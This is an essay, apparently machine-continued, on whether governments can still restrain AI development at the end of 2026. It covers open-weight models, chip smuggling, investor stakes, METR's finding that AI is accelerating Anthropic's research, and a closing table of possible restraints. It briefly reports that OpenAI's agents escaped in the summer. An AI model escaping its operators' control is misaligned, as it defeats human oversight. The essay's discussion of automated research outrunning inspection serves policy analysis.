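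Grace warns that her models probably aren't very good, and this result holds only if your rival uses your research. But it does show that a rival's racing isn't enough reason for you to race too.

### Copies everywhere

The claim that too many people already have the technology is most convincing for open-weight models. In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, led the White House to consider banning Chinese open models from the United States. In *AI #178*, Zvi called Kimi K3 excellent but in line with existing trends, and thought a ban would be unwise. A ban could have kept American companies from using the model, but it could not have stopped people in other countries from using it or deleted the existing copies.

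The research group Epoch AI compared models released from 2023 to the end of 2025 and found that China's best trailed America's by seven months on average, with a range of about four to fourteen months. If the United States alone had stopped at some level of capability, China might have reached that level within about a year. It might have taken longer than the average suggests, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs.

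Comparisons like this cover only models that companies have released. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had finished training three models more advanced than any it sold. The gap between the models the public can download and those the leading companies have internally is therefore larger than the published one.

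Training also gets cheaper. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four, even if chips get no cheaper. A government that wants to keep today's AI abilities from becoming widely available would have to restrict more developers each year, and would probably fail eventually.

Reaching a given level of AI capability gets cheaper over time, but companies are spending more to go beyond it. Building the most capable models still requires huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. Governments can therefore still limit the newest models even though older ones have spread, provided they can keep track of the chips.

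They have not always managed to. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia amid allegations that included the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of its chips into China, according to Zvi. Kahn notes that Nvidia's board later reinstated Huang after deciding that he posed no risk to national security. A Chinese company may not need to smuggle chips if it can lease them. In *AI #189*, Zvi asked why the United States was letting the Chinese company Tencent lease 100,000 chips.

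A leased chip at least has an owner who knows where it is and can cut off the customer. Smuggled chips are the greater problem for an agreement, because inspectors wouldn't know to look for them. If smuggling on this scale continues, a limit on large training runs will become harder to enforce every year.

### The money

Companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI data centres, and much of the public has money at stake. At the end of 2025, seven big technology companies, most of which were investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the stock index that many Americans' retirement savings track. Someone with $90,000 in an S&P 500 fund had about $30,000 in those companies, and would have lost about $15,000 if a halt had cut their value in half.

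After Huang resigned, share prices fell so far that President Trump intervened to get him reinstated, as Zvi recounts in *AI #196*. A president who intervenes over the loss of one chief executive is unlikely to welcome a halt to the whole industry. Anthropic went public the same month, so it now has public shareholders too. The listing also created new fortunes, some of more than $100 million, according to Kahn's newsletter.

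However, the cost depends on what governments stop. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year from its existing models and spends $30 billion on training their successors. A one-year cap on training would not stop it from selling its existing models, and would reduce its spending. If the cap also applied to its rivals, it would not lose customers to a newer model. Its share price would probably still fall, because investors are paying for the models they expect later.

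A ban on running existing models would be far more expensive, because it would take away the income itself.

The money at stake in AI is a strong reason to doubt that governments will order a long, general halt, but a weaker reason to doubt that a short or narrow one is possible. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and Anthropic postponed its next model just before it sold shares to the public. Large industries have also lost fights with regulators before. The makers of leaded petrol did, but it took about fifty years, so their case gives little reason to expect that regulators could restrain AI quickly.

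### AI that speeds up AI research

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

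METR's main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released.

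METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Staff told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants and that AI makes few contributions entirely on its own, but METR saw signs that this would change soon.

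Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, someone who does the other half 12 times as fast will finish the project only about 1.8 times as fast.

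In July, Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from this that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his METR colleagues rejected his assumptions and his conclusion.

The November finding has serious limits. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. METR studied only one company, and the Indian Express reports that Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data.

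Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of a roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a difficulty for anyone who wants proof before acting, because publishing the proof could make the problem worse. His argument is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. Regulators could get around the difficulty by reading the full version in confidence.

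There are still good reasons to take the finding seriously. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Zvi writes that the November report's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

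Two weeks later an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Kahn reports that many people took this as another sign that recursive self-improvement was near, reasoning that a system that could do this could probably also find better ways to build AI. That may be true, but a proof is easier to check than a new research direction, because a computer can check it. METR's index may already overstate the models' abilities on tasks of this kind.

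The acceleration leaves less time for an agreement but does not rule one out. If governments needed two years to negotiate limits, a doubled pace would mean four years' worth of progress at the old rate before the limits took effect, or between 2.6 and 6 years' worth across METR's range. The pace may also keep rising. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, although it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but this relies on only one year of data from one company.

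METR's work also suggests how a limit on automated research might operate. Anthropic showed METR records of its training compute, its spending on AI agents and the code each team produced. An inspector with a legal right to the same records could see whether AI was taking over the research. Today that research also involves many people, any of whom could report a violation. If AI systems come to do most of it, a secret project will need far fewer staff and be much harder to expose.

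### When people believe it is too late

In her essay, Grace also criticised people in AI safety who treated technology as a path humanity has to follow. She replied that people hardly pursue most of the technologies they could. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have held back from cloning people or altering their genes, though no treaty obliges them to. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

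Progress can be slow even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould could kill bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people assume.

The vaccine ban shows that restraint can last, but also that it can lead to a great many deaths. None of her examples, including penicillin in the 1930s, had nearly as much support as AI, which now receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Like Maas's survey of technological restraint, her cases are evidence that new technologies aren't inevitable, but they give little reason to think today's AI companies will stop.

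Another of her points has held up better. She noticed that people tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, so they dismiss a delay that can't last forever, or a rule that would miss a single project, as worthless. That reasoning would make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty pointless, because a few countries still acquired nuclear weapons.

Believing that AI is unstoppable also makes it harder to stop. An engineer who is sure that someone else will build superintelligence has less reason to refuse to work on it, and an official who thinks restraint is hopeless will not fund inspection research. Someone can reject this belief without expecting superintelligence to kill everyone. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames the technology industry for the idea that technical advance is nearly "an inevitable law of nature". It is just as critical of the extinction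 warnings, which it says journalists accept too readily because they come from people who build AI.

Prospect finds it odd that Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 caused such alarm, because he was a junior researcher saying nothing new. Zvi calls what followed a *preference cascade*, which may explain the reaction. Many people may keep a view private because they think no one else shares it. When a few speak up, others learn that they are not alone, and opinion seems to change suddenly. Zvi reports that by early October more people had resigned and New York City had held a day of testimony.

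The escapes of OpenAI's agents that summer had probably made people more open to restraint. President Trump still rejected a slowdown, but political support for restraint grew in the same months that the technology accelerated, so the chance of an agreement does not always shrink as AI advances. That support can also fade, and it will be of little use unless a workable proposal is ready before then.

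### Which restraints are still possible

Governments can still get a model taken offline if only its developer has the weights. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable was offline for a few weeks. In *AI #175*, Zvi calls the episode a fiasco but says it set a precedent that the US government can order a company to take a model down on 90 minutes' notice. Such an order could not have taken Kimi K3 out of use once people had downloaded its weights.

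Whether to allow open weights is a new decision with every model. Governments that were too late for one generation can still stop developers from publishing the weights of the next, as long as every country with a leading developer takes part.

A ban on superintelligence looks like the easiest restraint to agree on, because nobody would have to give up anything they have today. But to enforce it, governments would have to limit the training and automated research that might lead to superintelligence. If small groups could do both in secret, the ban would become unenforceable before superintelligence existed.

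| Measure | Still possible at the end of 2026? | What would close the window |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing released models | Yes, if only the developer has the weights. No for open-weight models. | Someone publishes or steals the weights. Heavy reliance on a model by hospitals, banks or armies would make withdrawal much harder. |
| Barring new open weights | Yes, for models that developers have not yet published. The United States and China would both have to take part. | A developer publishes a model with the abilities that governments wanted to hold back, or training one becomes cheap enough for small groups. |
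| Capping the largest training runs | Yes, while they need tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers. | Smuggled and untracked chips accumulate, better algorithms bring dangerous runs below what inspectors can detect, or developers learn to spread such runs over many small sites. |
| Limiting automated AI research | Yes, while people still direct the work and companies keep records of it. This window may be the shortest. | AI systems do the research with few people involved, on hardware that inspectors can't find. |
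| Banning superintelligence | Yes, since nobody has built it, but only if governments can also enforce limits on training and research. | Those limits become unenforceable, or someone builds it. |
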